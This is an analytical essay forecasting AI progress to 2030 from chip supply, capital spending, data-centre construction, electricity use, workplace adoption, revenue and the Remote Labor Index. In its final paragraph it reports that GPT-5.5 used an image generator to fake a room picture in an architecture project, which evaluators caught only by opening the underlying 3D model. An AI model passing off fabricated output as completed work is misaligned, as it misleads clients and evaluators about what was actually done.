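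Memory and packaging are easily overlooked limits on the supply of AI chips. An AI chip needs very fast memory right beside the processor, and joining the two takes a specialised process called advanced packaging. If memory or packaging is in short supply, making more processors won't produce more working AI chips.

If a data centre takes just over two years to build and a model then takes nine months to train, as in the table, construction has to start by about February 2028 for the model to be ready in December 2030. A chip factory started in 2027 would probably open too late to matter, so the chips for 2030 will mostly come from factories that already exist or are under construction.

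### What the largest companies spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft raised their combined capital expenditure from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025, Quartz (2026) reports. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports spending of over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. The Financial Times figure is $207 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The two figures apparently differ because Fitzgerald includes Amazon's finance leases.

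Not all of this money buys AI chips. Amazon spent $79 billion in the quarter, including $51 billion on its cloud business. About 35% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to data centres, and the rest went to servers and networking equipment.

How much computing power the money buys also depends on prices. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Spending of $730 billion in 2026 would be 77% more than in 2025, so it should buy about 2.6 times as much computing power (1.77 × 1.49). This is close to the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measures in the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide.

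Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, unless AI companies deliberately slow down. That would be another record, but only 37% more than in 2026. If prices improve as before, the same calculation implies that the money would buy about twice as much computing power as in 2026, so growth would slow from 2.6-fold to twofold. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion, which would imply growth of about 2.4-fold. SpaceX, which owns Colossus, could make up some of the difference, since it plans to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027.

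Investors are becoming less comfortable with these sums. The four companies had $62 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) in the year to September, 70% less than the year before. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Together with Oracle, the four companies issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. They lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their results.

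Money doesn't seem to be the tightest limit yet. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Google also has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, which it can't easily abandon. A loss of investor confidence in 2027 would probably affect data centres due in 2029 and 2030 more than those due in 2028.

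Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in its latest quarter, while analysts had expected $50.7 billion, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Microsoft also lowered its 2026 spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion, but only because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it. A cut caused by a lack of demand would be a much worse sign for AI.

### Announced, contracted, under construction and operating

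News reports often describe planned and working data centres in the same terms, even though a company can abandon an announced project at little cost.

| Stage | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | OpenAI's Stargate programme had plans for about 7 gigawatts in May 2026 and a target of 10 | The developer finds no money, site or power |
| Contracted | Google has $152 billion of leases and other obligations that have not yet begun | The supplier delivers late or the parties renegotiate |
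| Under construction | Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, already partly open, should reach 2,263 megawatts in spring 2028 | Equipment or electricity arrives late |
| Operating | Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site could draw 1,037 megawatts in November 2026 | The chips stand idle or do other work |

Adding up the rows would count some buildings several times, because one project passes through all four stages. The power figures can also cover different things. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* counts only the power for computing equipment, while developers often quote the power for the whole site, including cooling.

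Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, may be almost on schedule. Its developer aimed for 1.2 gigawatts by 2026, and in November Epoch AI put the site's computing equipment at 824 megawatts. Epoch AI usually assumes that a site of this kind needs about 40% more power than its computing equipment, which brings the total to 1.15 gigawatts. Without that adjustment, the site seems to be a third short of its target.

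In Epoch AI's data from June, Abilene was the only one of eight Stargate sites with any chips running. Even Abilene's November capacity is only about a sixth of the 7 gigawatts that OpenAI had planned.

Developers have announced more than 350 data centre campuses of over 100 megawatts since early 2021, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). North America accounts for 80% of the power capacity in the 2025 proposals. Developers of the largest projects plan to generate their own electricity off the grid. They won't have to wait for a grid connection, but they will have to get a power plant built as well as a data centre.

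Epoch AI adds a planned site to its database only once construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. This excludes most projects that companies cancel before building, so the database is a better guide to capacity in 2028 than a list of announcements. But Epoch AI estimates that it covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%.

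Epoch AI considers delays more likely than early completions, but the projected completion date for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana has moved earlier. Epoch AI's essay on lead times put it in late 2029 or 2030, and the November 2026 list puts it in 2028.

The largest data centre by computing power is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which matches 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for comparing sites. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In June, Epoch AI expected no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to the trend around the end of that year. The absence of a larger site in the first half of 2027 would therefore be no reason to lower the probability of rapid progress. Delays that left Hyperion and competing sites unfinished in late 2028 would justify lowering it.

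### How much computing power is feasible by 2030

The best-known projection, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), estimated that chip supply would allow a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. The estimate ranged from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰, and even the low end was 5,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run.

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any training run with a public estimate. Companies rarely publish such figures, so larger runs may exist. Epoch AI's 2024 projection is 1,800 times the Grok 4 figure, with a range of 200 to 10,000 times. The table shows what different growth rates would produce.

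| Growth in training compute from Grok 4 | Largest run by the end of 2030, compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|
| Fivefold a year throughout, the trend since 2020 | 7,000 times |
| Fivefold a year to the end of 2027, then 2.5-fold | 870 times |
| 2.5-fold a year throughout | 150 times |

If the trend continued until the end of 2030, the largest training run would need about four times the computing power in Epoch AI's central estimate, which is still within its range. If growth had to slow from 2028, the largest run would be about an eighth of the size the trend implies.

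Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips partly because companies have trained for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and should reach its useful limit of nine months around 2027 (90% range 2025 to 2029). A company planning a longer run would do better to start later with better chips and methods. The largest single site has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, which combined with longer training gives 4.6-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the fivefold trend. If training time stops growing and sites keep growing at the same rate, training compute will grow only 3.3-fold a year.

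AI companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If they used 25% and their computing power grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would be 40% in 2026, 64% in 2027 and slightly over 100% in 2028, which is impossible. So they could keep up fourfold growth for about two years, but not until 2030.

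Spending has a similar limit. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026. If it kept growing 77% a year, it would double about every 15 months and reach 11% of today's GDP by late 2029.

In its essay on lead times, Epoch AI argues that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to a project. A company that wants $100 million of chips can buy them, but one that wants $300 billion worth may need new factories to be built. Investors would also rather see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, and longer projects make them wait longer to find out. If the trend at the time had continued, a company would have had a trillion-dollar cluster of chips around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

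This slowdown had not appeared in the leading companies' spending by late 2026. The essay put OpenAI's compute spending growth at 2.2-fold a year, but Epoch AI's November 2026 estimates are threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. The argument could still be right about future projects that are larger and slower. Epoch AI itself names several ways to shorten the wait, including applying for permits before the money is available. Worldwide growth in new computing capacity did fall, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI says signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

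A shortage of text could also hold back the largest training runs. A common approximation is

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. An older rule of thumb was 20 tokens per parameter. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that 240 may be best for models that use only a small part of their parameters at a time. At that ratio, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times as many as Grok 4's, would need 400 trillion tokens, compared with about 115 trillion under the older rule. The largest public archive of web pages has about 240 trillion tokens before filtering.

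Research cited in the post finds that repeated text is nearly as useful as new text for up to five passes, so 240 trillion tokens can substitute for 1,200 trillion. The need for text grows with the square root of computing power, so three times as much text is enough for a run nine times larger. If runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4, they would reach that size in early 2028. Companies can also train on images, video and AI-generated text, so the limited supply of text is a reason to expect lower returns from larger runs rather than a halt at a particular date.

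### How better algorithms weaken the link

A forecaster who knew exactly how many chips there would be in 2030 would still be unsure what AI could do with them, because algorithms also improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 81 units of compute to train at the end of 2026 will take only one unit at the end of 2030.

Small differences in the rate of algorithmic progress matter as much as large differences in chip supply. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that automating most cognitive work takes 10,000 times the effective compute available at the end of 2026. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be 39 times larger after four years. Threefold annual gains from algorithms would then raise effective compute to about 3,200 times the 2026 level, roughly a third of what is needed. Fourfold gains would raise it to 10,000 times. Both rates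 are within the range of 1.6 to 4.5 that an older Epoch model used.

Counting operations can miss other improvements too. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips also have better memory and faster connections. Meta has told investors that it expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, but this refers to the cost of running the models, not of training them.

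A shortage of chips could also slow the improvement of algorithms, because researchers need chips for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that this link is very strong. It measures how fast time horizons have grown for each unit of growth in computing power, and keeps that ratio fixed:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

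Growth here is measured in doublings per year, so fivefold annual growth is 2.3 doublings and twofold growth is one. If horizons double every four months while computing power grows fivefold a year, horizons will double about every nine months once computing power grows twofold a year.

The paper bases its forecast on OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. The earlier table put the 2,000-hour horizon at 80% success in the summer of 2029. If growth fell from fivefold to twofold at the start of 2028, that horizon would arrive in the second half of 2031, about two years later and past the 2030 deadline.

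Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that the need for experiments probably would not prevent AI from speeding up its own improvement on a fixed number of chips. It is presented as a rough note, with limited confidence in its methods. Without better evidence on how much research depends on large experiments, both views are defensible, and they give very different probabilities of rapid progress if chips run short.

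### What AI's share of electricity would show

Converting the economists' three medians into likelihoods requires one more assumption, about how far the true share might be from each median. This calculation uses a lognormal distribution, which suits quantities that forecasters tend to get wrong by a factor rather than a fixed amount. With a spread of 0.5, the true share has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 1.65 of the median, which for moderate progress means between 3.0% and 8.1%.

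Leaving out a constant that cancels, the likelihood of seeing a share *x* in a scenario with median *m* is

likelihood = exp(−(ln(*x*/*m*))² / (2 × 0.5²))

If AI uses 7.4% of US electricity, the likelihoods are 0.065 for slow progress, 0.71 for moderate and 1 for rapid. Multiplying them by the economists' average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0% gives 0.025, 0.337 and 0.140. Dividing each by their sum gives the new probabilities in the third row below.

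| AI's share of US electricity in 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 71% | 28% | 2% |
| 4.9% | 18% | 68% | 14% |
| 7.4% | 5% | 67% | 28% |
| 10% | 2% | 58% | 40% |

The median economist expects a share of 7.4% if progress is rapid, but even if the share reached that level, moderate progress would still be more than twice as likely as rapid progress. Most of the probability lost by the slow scenario goes to the moderate one, as in the earlier example of five-day software jobs.

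Nobody knows the right spread, and the result depends on it.

| Spread | Slow, if the share is 7.4% | Rapid, if the share is 7.4% | Rapid, if the share is 2.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Under 1% | 43% | Under 1% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 28% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 22% | 5% |
| 1.0 | 25% | 18% | 9% |

With a spread of 1.0, which allows for errors of a factor of 2.7 either way, even a large surprise hardly changes the probability of rapid progress. A spread of 0.3 seems too narrow for a forecast several years ahead.

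The economists may also have underestimated AI's electricity use in every scenario. Their median forecast for AI's share of US electricity use in 2030 under slow progress was 2.3%, which is 11.5 gigawatts if total use averages 500 gigawatts, a little more than today. The five largest sites on Epoch AI's list should all be complete by the end of 2028, with a combined 9.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. With cooling, they would draw roughly 11 to 13 gigawatts at full capacity. Data centres don't always run at full capacity, and some of these sites may be late, but the five could still use nearly as much electricity as the economists expected all AI to use under slow progress.

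A share of 7.4% could mean that slow progress has become less likely, or that the economists underestimated how much companies would build regardless of what AI could do. If all three medians should have been about 1.5 times higher, 7.4% would be the expected share under moderate progress, and observing it would leave the probability of rapid progress at 14%. Companies decided to build these sites before anyone knew what AI will be able to do in 2030, so this kind of error is quite plausible.

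The growth in spending since the economists answered is also weaker evidence than it seems. In January 2026 the four largest companies already planned to spend at least $640 billion that year, so the later figure of $730 billion is at most 14% more than someone who knew those plans would have expected. If AI's share of electricity in 2030 rose by the same proportion, from 4.9% to 5.6%, the probability of rapid progress would rise from 14% to 18%, assuming a spread of 0.5. The update should be smaller than that, because spending in 2026 is only a rough guide to electricity use in 2030.

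### Shortages and breakthroughs

In the first of the two tables, a low share of electricity cuts the probability of rapid progress to about an eighth of its starting value, while a high share only doubles it. Chips and power are close to necessary for rapid progress but not sufficient, because a company can fill a gigawatt data centre with chips and still fail to produce a reliable household robot.

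A shortage has this effect only if it keeps computing power below what rapid progress would need. A waiting list for chips isn't enough to show this, because demand already exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and AI has kept improving. Several years in which new computing capacity grew by only 20% or 30% would be much stronger evidence.

Electricity use could also stay low without any shortage. AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so a kilowatt-hour should power almost four times as much computing in 2030 as in 2026. The economists may have allowed for this, but if efficiency improves faster than they expected, a low figure for AI's share of electricity will be weaker evidence against rapid progress.

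The case for a large downward update is weakest if a research breakthrough could bring rapid progress with little extra computing power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave AlphaFold as an example of progress without record computing power. AlphaFold made great progress on a long-standing problem in biology, but this specialised system could do very little of what the rapid scenario requires. A more relevant breakthrough would be a new method that lets AI learn a job from a few examples, as people do. Companies could use it on the chips they already have.

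Suppose a quarter of the futures with rapid progress come from such a breakthrough, and AI's electricity use in those futures looks like the slow scenario's. With a spread of 0.5, a share of 2.3% would then lower the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 7%, rather than to 2%. If only a tenth of the rapid futures came from a breakthrough, the probability would fall to 4%. The same possibility has less effect when electricity use is high. If the fraction is again a quarter, a share of 7.4% would raise the probability to 23% instead of 28%.

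A breakthrough late in 2030 would affect the evidence in much the same way, even if it needed a lot of computing power to spread, because the panel could recognise a new ability before companies had time to build the data centres to sell it.

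## Evidence from adoption, use and revenue

AI use is less direct evidence of capability than test results are. The three scenarios describe capability, and use can lag behind it or spread without much of it. Almost every office worker has a spellchecker, for example, but it does only one narrow task. Even the slow scenario describes AI as "a capable assisting technology", so AI could help with most office work and progress might still count as slow.

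Some people also use AI for many more tasks than others who do similar work. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, find that in 80% of occupations and for 40% of job tasks, at least one worker in five uses generative AI, but usually fewer than half do. Most of these workers could use the same chatbots, so the difference probably comes from habits, training and employers' rules. If those who use AI less copied their colleagues, use would rise sharply without any improvement in AI.

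### What each measure counts

American figures for AI use range from about 2% to about 40%, depending on what they count.

| What the measure counts | Latest figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that use AI in any business function | Just over 21% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| The same, with each business weighted by its number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Employed adults who used generative AI for work in the past week | 39.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |
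| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Working hours saved by generative AI | 2.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |

The first two rows come from the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses. TechInformed reports the 21%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives the 32%, which is weighted by employment, and an unweighted 18% for the same months. The weighted figure is higher because large firms use AI more. For example, if one company with 910 employees uses AI and nine companies with 10 employees each don't, 10% of businesses use AI, but that one company employs 91% of the workers.

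The other three rows come from a quarterly survey of adults aged 18 to 64, which The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* summarises. (FRED is the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.)

Weighting by employees explains only part of the gap between businesses and workers. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. Businesses that reported using AI employ only 32% of workers, so even if all their employees used it, the remaining users must work for businesses that reported no AI use, perhaps because managers don't know about it, or for employers outside the survey, such as government offices.

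Counting users also treats someone who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as someone who uses it all day. If AI users work average hours, they use it for about 16% of their working time (6.3% divided by 39.2%), or nearly six and a half hours of a 40-hour week. The equivalent figure for the third quarter of 2024 was just under six hours. About three quarters of the growth in assisted hours since then came from new users, and a quarter from heavier use. Heavier use would be the better sign of improving AI, because new users may only be trying what their colleagues have used for years. AI companies' counts of weekly users are even less informative about work, since they can include people who use AI only outside their jobs.

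Of these measures, hours saved comes closest to measuring an effect on output, but it depends on people's own estimates of how much longer their work would have taken without AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* counts non-users as saving nothing. The figures imply that AI saves about 21 minutes for each hour it assists, down from about 23 minutes in late 2024. This number should have risen if better models were making each assisted hour much more productive, although newer users may have less suitable work, which would hide some improvement.

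The survey could also understate large gains, because its highest answer option is "more than 4 additional hours". Someone who saves 20 hours gives the same answer as someone who saves five. People may misjudge the time they save, which could partly explain why Anthropic's staff reported a much larger coding uplift than METR measured.

### A new question and an expected answer

The Census Bureau changed its question about AI use in November 2025, which makes business adoption seem to have grown faster than it did. The Bureau used to ask whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks whether it uses AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that uses AI only to write advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

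At the beginning of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that many did. By the end of the year, about 18% did, but the survey had changed the wording of its question. Under the old wording, adoption had grown 68% in the year to September, according to Allen. Another six months at that pace would have raised 9% to only about 12%, so the new wording may account for roughly six of the nine additional percentage points.

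Firms' plans have become a good guide to their AI use six months later. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Forecasters who knew about the late-2025 plans had almost no reason to change their forecasts when the 21% figure came out.

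The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that from December 2025 to early May 2026, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI six months later. If 22% are using it in the autumn, that would match the forecast, while 35% would be a surprise. Even then, firms could have become less cautious without AI having become more capable.

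### What assisted hours would show in 2030

The economists' medians from Karger and colleagues for assisted hours in 2030 are 8.0% under slow progress, 12.9% under moderate and 24.2% under rapid. The lognormal calculation used for electricity use can also be applied to these medians, again with a spread of 0.5. Under moderate progress, it gives about a two-thirds chance that the true share is between 7.8% and 21%.

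If the share turns out to be 24.2%, the likelihoods are 0.086 for slow progress, 0.453 for moderate and 1 for rapid. Multiplying them by the economists' average probabilities gives 0.033, 0.215 and 0.140, which add up to 0.388. Rapid progress then has a probability of 0.140/0.388, or 36%.

| Working hours assisted in 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0% | 55% | 43% | 2% |
| 12.9% | 31% | 61% | 8% |
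| 24.2% | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 30% | 5% | 45% | 50% |

The share has to reach nearly 16% before it raises the probability of rapid progress above 14%. If it matches the economists' unconditional median forecast of 10.1%, the probability falls to 4%.

A share of electricity equal to the rapid scenario's median raised the probability of rapid progress only to 28%. Assisted hours distinguish rapid from moderate progress better because the rapid median is 1.9 times the moderate one for hours, but only 1.5 times for electricity. At the rapid median, the likelihood ratio between rapid and moderate progress is therefore 2.2 for hours and 1.4 for electricity. Electricity distinguishes slow from moderate progress better, since those medians differ by a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.6 for hours.

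If both measures reached their rapid medians, multiplying the likelihoods would give 47%. That is too high because multiplying assumes the measures are independent, and people's use of AI consumes some of the electricity.

The spread of 0.5 is a convenient choice, and it may be too narrow for adoption. A share of 24.2% would raise the probability of rapid progress to 73% with a spread of 0.3, but only to 25% with a spread of 0.7. People seem to disagree a lot about adoption even when they assume the same AI progress. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist expects AI to assist with 62% of working hours in 2050, and the median superforecaster expects 33%.

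The share of hours assisted by AI also depends on how long people have had to adopt it. Economists expect the share to reach 25% by 2050 if AI progress is slow, slightly more than they expect in 2030 if progress is rapid. Faster adoption of mediocre AI could therefore be mistaken for rapid progress.

The size of the update also depends on the economists' starting point. Karger and colleagues compare the forecasts with a 2024 estimate of 3.35%, while the series on FRED gives 4.1% for the third quarter of 2024. If economists were thinking in multiples of the lower figure, all three medians should be about 22% higher to match the FRED series. A share of 24.2% would then raise the probability of rapid progress to 24% instead of 36%.

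The calculation also assumes that better AI always means more assisted hours, but this may not be true if AI begins to replace people. Suppose 30 of 100 workers use AI for half their time, so it assists with 15% of all hours. If AI then takes over 20 of those 30 jobs completely, 10 of the remaining 80 workers use it, and it assists with only about 6% of the hours that people still work. AI would be doing more work than before, but the lower share could be mistaken for slow progress. Anyone using this measure should check whether employment has fallen in the same occupations.

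The share was 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, after growing about 28% a year since late 2024. The table shows what the share would be by mid-2030 at that rate or a different one.

| Growth from 6.3% | Share in mid-2030 | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of percentage points each year | 11% | 5% |
| 28% a year | 17% | 17% |
| 40% a year | 24% | 36% |

Adoption is thus growing more slowly than the rapid scenario's median requires. But a straight-line projection to 11% doesn't justify cutting the probability estimate from 14% to 5% now. Growth could speed up or slow down over four years, and in the rapid scenario much of the capability might arrive near the end. The slow scenario's median looks easy to reach, since it requires growth of only 6% a year from here. That may be evidence against slow progress, or economists may have underestimated adoption in every scenario.

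### Revenue as a test of forecasts

Revenue provides a different, quicker test. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to forecast the annual recurring revenue of the top AI company at the end of December 2026. Annual recurring revenue is the value of subscriptions, model access and other continuing sales, scaled up to a year. Companies qualify if more than half their revenue comes from AI models, tools or services, so OpenAI and Anthropic qualify but Google, Microsoft and Nvidia don't.

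The chart that respondents saw showed $10 billion, OpenAI's figure for June 2025. The question also mentioned a report of $12 billion for July, which the chart omitted because OpenAI hadn't confirmed it. A single unconfirmed number is a poor basis for a growth rate, but the two figures together would imply growth of 20% in a month, or almost ninefold if sustained for a year.

| Annual growth from $10 billion in June 2025 | Recurring revenue in December 2026 |
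|---|---|
| Twofold | $28 billion |
| Threefold | $52 billion |
| Fivefold | $112 billion |

The baseline was four to eight months old when people answered. If revenue was tripling each year, it would have doubled in eight months, so someone who answered in February without checking for a newer figure would have started from half the current value.

Extrapolating OpenAI alone would also be a mistake, because the question is about whichever company is ahead in December. Suppose one company starts with $10 billion and grows threefold a year, while a rival starts with $4 billion and grows tenfold. After 18 months the first has $52 billion and the rival has $126 billion. The August forecast by the AI Futures Project put Anthropic's recent growth at tenfold a year, so a change of leader was a real possibility.

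The question will probably be resolved without audited accounts, because company announcements and updates to investors count. If there are none, the answer is the median of estimates from at least three reputable business news outlets, published by April 2027. Such reports often rely on unnamed sources. Recurring revenue also differs from revenue booked over the year. A company with $5 billion in recurring sales in December has a $60 billion run rate, even if it took in only $35 billion during the year. When a cloud provider resells a model for $100 and keeps $20, the AI company might report either $100 or $80 as revenue.

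Respondents gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile, so each can see how surprising the result was. If revenue exceeds most economists' 90th percentiles, that is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, because they all forecast the same number and one unexpected product could make them all wrong together.

The researchers didn't ask for revenue under each scenario, so a forecaster has to supply her own likelihoods before she can update on it. Suppose she thinks revenue above $50 billion has a 60% chance if rapid progress is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so seeing that revenue raises her probability of rapid progress from 14% to 20%.

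### What fast revenue would show

Revenue is better evidence than a count of free users because customers have to pay for the product. A company that renews a large contract after a year has also had time to find out whether AI helps.

But AI companies can charge less than their costs. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and uses $60 of computing, investors pay the other $40, and sales can grow for as long as they keep doing so. Suppose a company charges $300 for a programming job that takes $600 of computing, when a freelancer would charge $480. The customer saves money, but AI hasn't met the scenarios' cost condition, because the computing costs more than the freelancer. Revenue can also understate growth in use when prices fall. If the price of a task drops by 90% and customers buy five times as many, revenue halves.

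It also matters who the customers are. Revenue that comes mostly from programmers is evidence about the software row of the scenarios, but weak evidence about cancer research or plumbing. If a few large customers provide much of the revenue, one of them changing supplier can look like a collapse in demand. Some customers may be start-ups that pay for AI with investors' money, and their spending would then reflect hopes about the technology as much as experience with it.

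A firm can also buy more AI without producing much more. Suppose AI doubles the amount of code a software team writes, but the same three people have to review it. The team might release only 10% more features, and its customers might ignore most of those. The gain would look very large if measured by code, modest if measured by releases and close to zero if measured by what customers use. The AI company's revenue would probably rise with the amount of code, because the company charges for use.

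Workers' reports of the time AI saves them suggest that it has had a small effect on productivity so far. The share of work hours saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% in seven quarters. If workers had turned all that time into additional output, productivity growth would have been about a third of a percentage point a year higher. By comparison, economists expect a difference of 1.2 points between the slow and rapid scenarios. The actual effect could be smaller, because workers may have used some of the time for longer breaks, or larger, because the estimate leaves out improvements in quality.

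Industry-level evidence is mixed. A July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that early adopters' reasons for using AI didn't consistently match what happened later in their industries, TechInformed reports. This comparison is a weak test of whether AI helps the firms that use it, because most firms in an industry may not have adopted it, and their results would dilute any gain.

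Surveys that ask firms whether AI has raised their profits can miss gains that competition passes on to customers. If AI cuts every accountancy firm's costs by 20% and they all lower their fees to match, their clients benefit but the firms may report no effect on profit. A firm may also report higher profits because it cut too many staff and the damage hasn't appeared yet. Few firms can compare themselves with an identical one that didn't adopt AI, so many answers are probably guesses.

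Revenue would be stronger evidence of rapid progress if customers paid for finished work instead of access. A subscriber may keep paying for a tool that only helps her write emails. If customers paid only after accepting a completed five-day software project, and the price covered the cost of computing, their payments would be evidence that AI can do such projects reliably and cheaply enough to sell. But the moderate scenario includes projects of that length, so these sales would mainly be evidence against slow progress.

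## Evidence from AI systems at work

Results from real jobs are more direct evidence than revenue, electricity use or benchmark scores, because they show whether AI meets the scenarios' cost and reliability conditions, which most benchmarks leave out.

A good score on OpenAI's GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from many occupations, can mean little. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark came out, yet AI's economic effects remained muted. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that tasks like these are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do a whole job.

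The table compares the systems of late 2026 with five items from the scenarios. The last column is a rough judgment.

| Item | Best evidence | Human help | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | 41% success on a mix of freelance projects, not only software | A person writes the brief and checks the result | Slow, or close to it |
| Customer service | Companies' own counts of the chats AI handles | Staff take the harder cases | Probably slow |
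| Research | AI models at one company improve almost twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI | Researchers choose the questions and judge the answers | Between slow and moderate |
| Driverless cars | Taxis with no driver in parts of some cities | Remote staff advise cars that get stuck | Slow |
| Household robots | Demonstrations of separate chores | Remote operators help with unfamiliar chores | Slow at most |

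### Freelance projects and customer service

The Remote Labor Index is the best measure of how well AI systems do paid desk work. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced it in October 2025. It tests AI systems on 240 real projects from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, including floor plans, advertisements, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

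When the index came out, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by 10 November 2026, almost twice the score of the next model. That is 99 of 240 projects, which gives a 95% range of roughly 35% to 48%.

Fable 5.2's 41% completion rate doesn't show how reliable it is, because it might complete the same 41% of projects every time or have a 41% chance on any project. In the first case, a client could send it only the kind of work it can complete, while in the second, someone would need to check everything. Running each project several times would show which description is closer.

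The cost of using AI also depends on whether clients can predict which projects it will complete successfully. In July the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5, an earlier model, up to $150 of computing per project, according to its post *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The median project had cost $200 when a freelancer did it. If Fable 5.2 spent the full $150 every time and its successes were unpredictable, each accepted project would cost about $364 in computing ($150 divided by its acceptance rate of 0.4125), plus the cost of checking. If clients could tell in advance which projects would succeed, the cost would fall to $150.

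Part of the improvement since 2025 comes from a better setup. The first tests had a limit of $30 per project, and the later ones added a second AI agent that criticises the first agent's drafts. The score still counts in full because the scenarios are about what the best available system can do, but the gain from these setup changes is a one-off that companies can't repeat every year.

The Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months, but it can't double past 100%. It is better to extrapolate the odds of success (the share of projects that succeed divided by the share that fail), which rose about 27-fold in a year, from 0.026 to 0.70. Another 27-fold rise would bring the score to 95% in November 2027. If the odds doubled only half as many times, they would rise about fivefold and the score would reach 79%. A score near 80% in late 2027 would therefore not be very surprising.

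Even that wouldn't establish the moderate scenario's software item, that AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, because the median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and only some projects involve software. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* also excludes physical work, contact with clients and results that take months to judge. The score can't be converted into a time horizon either, because AI did no worse on projects that took people longer.

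Replacing expensive human evaluators with AI would have overstated GPT-5.5's performance. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, although people had accepted only 6.3% of its work. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a room, and evaluators could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model behind it.

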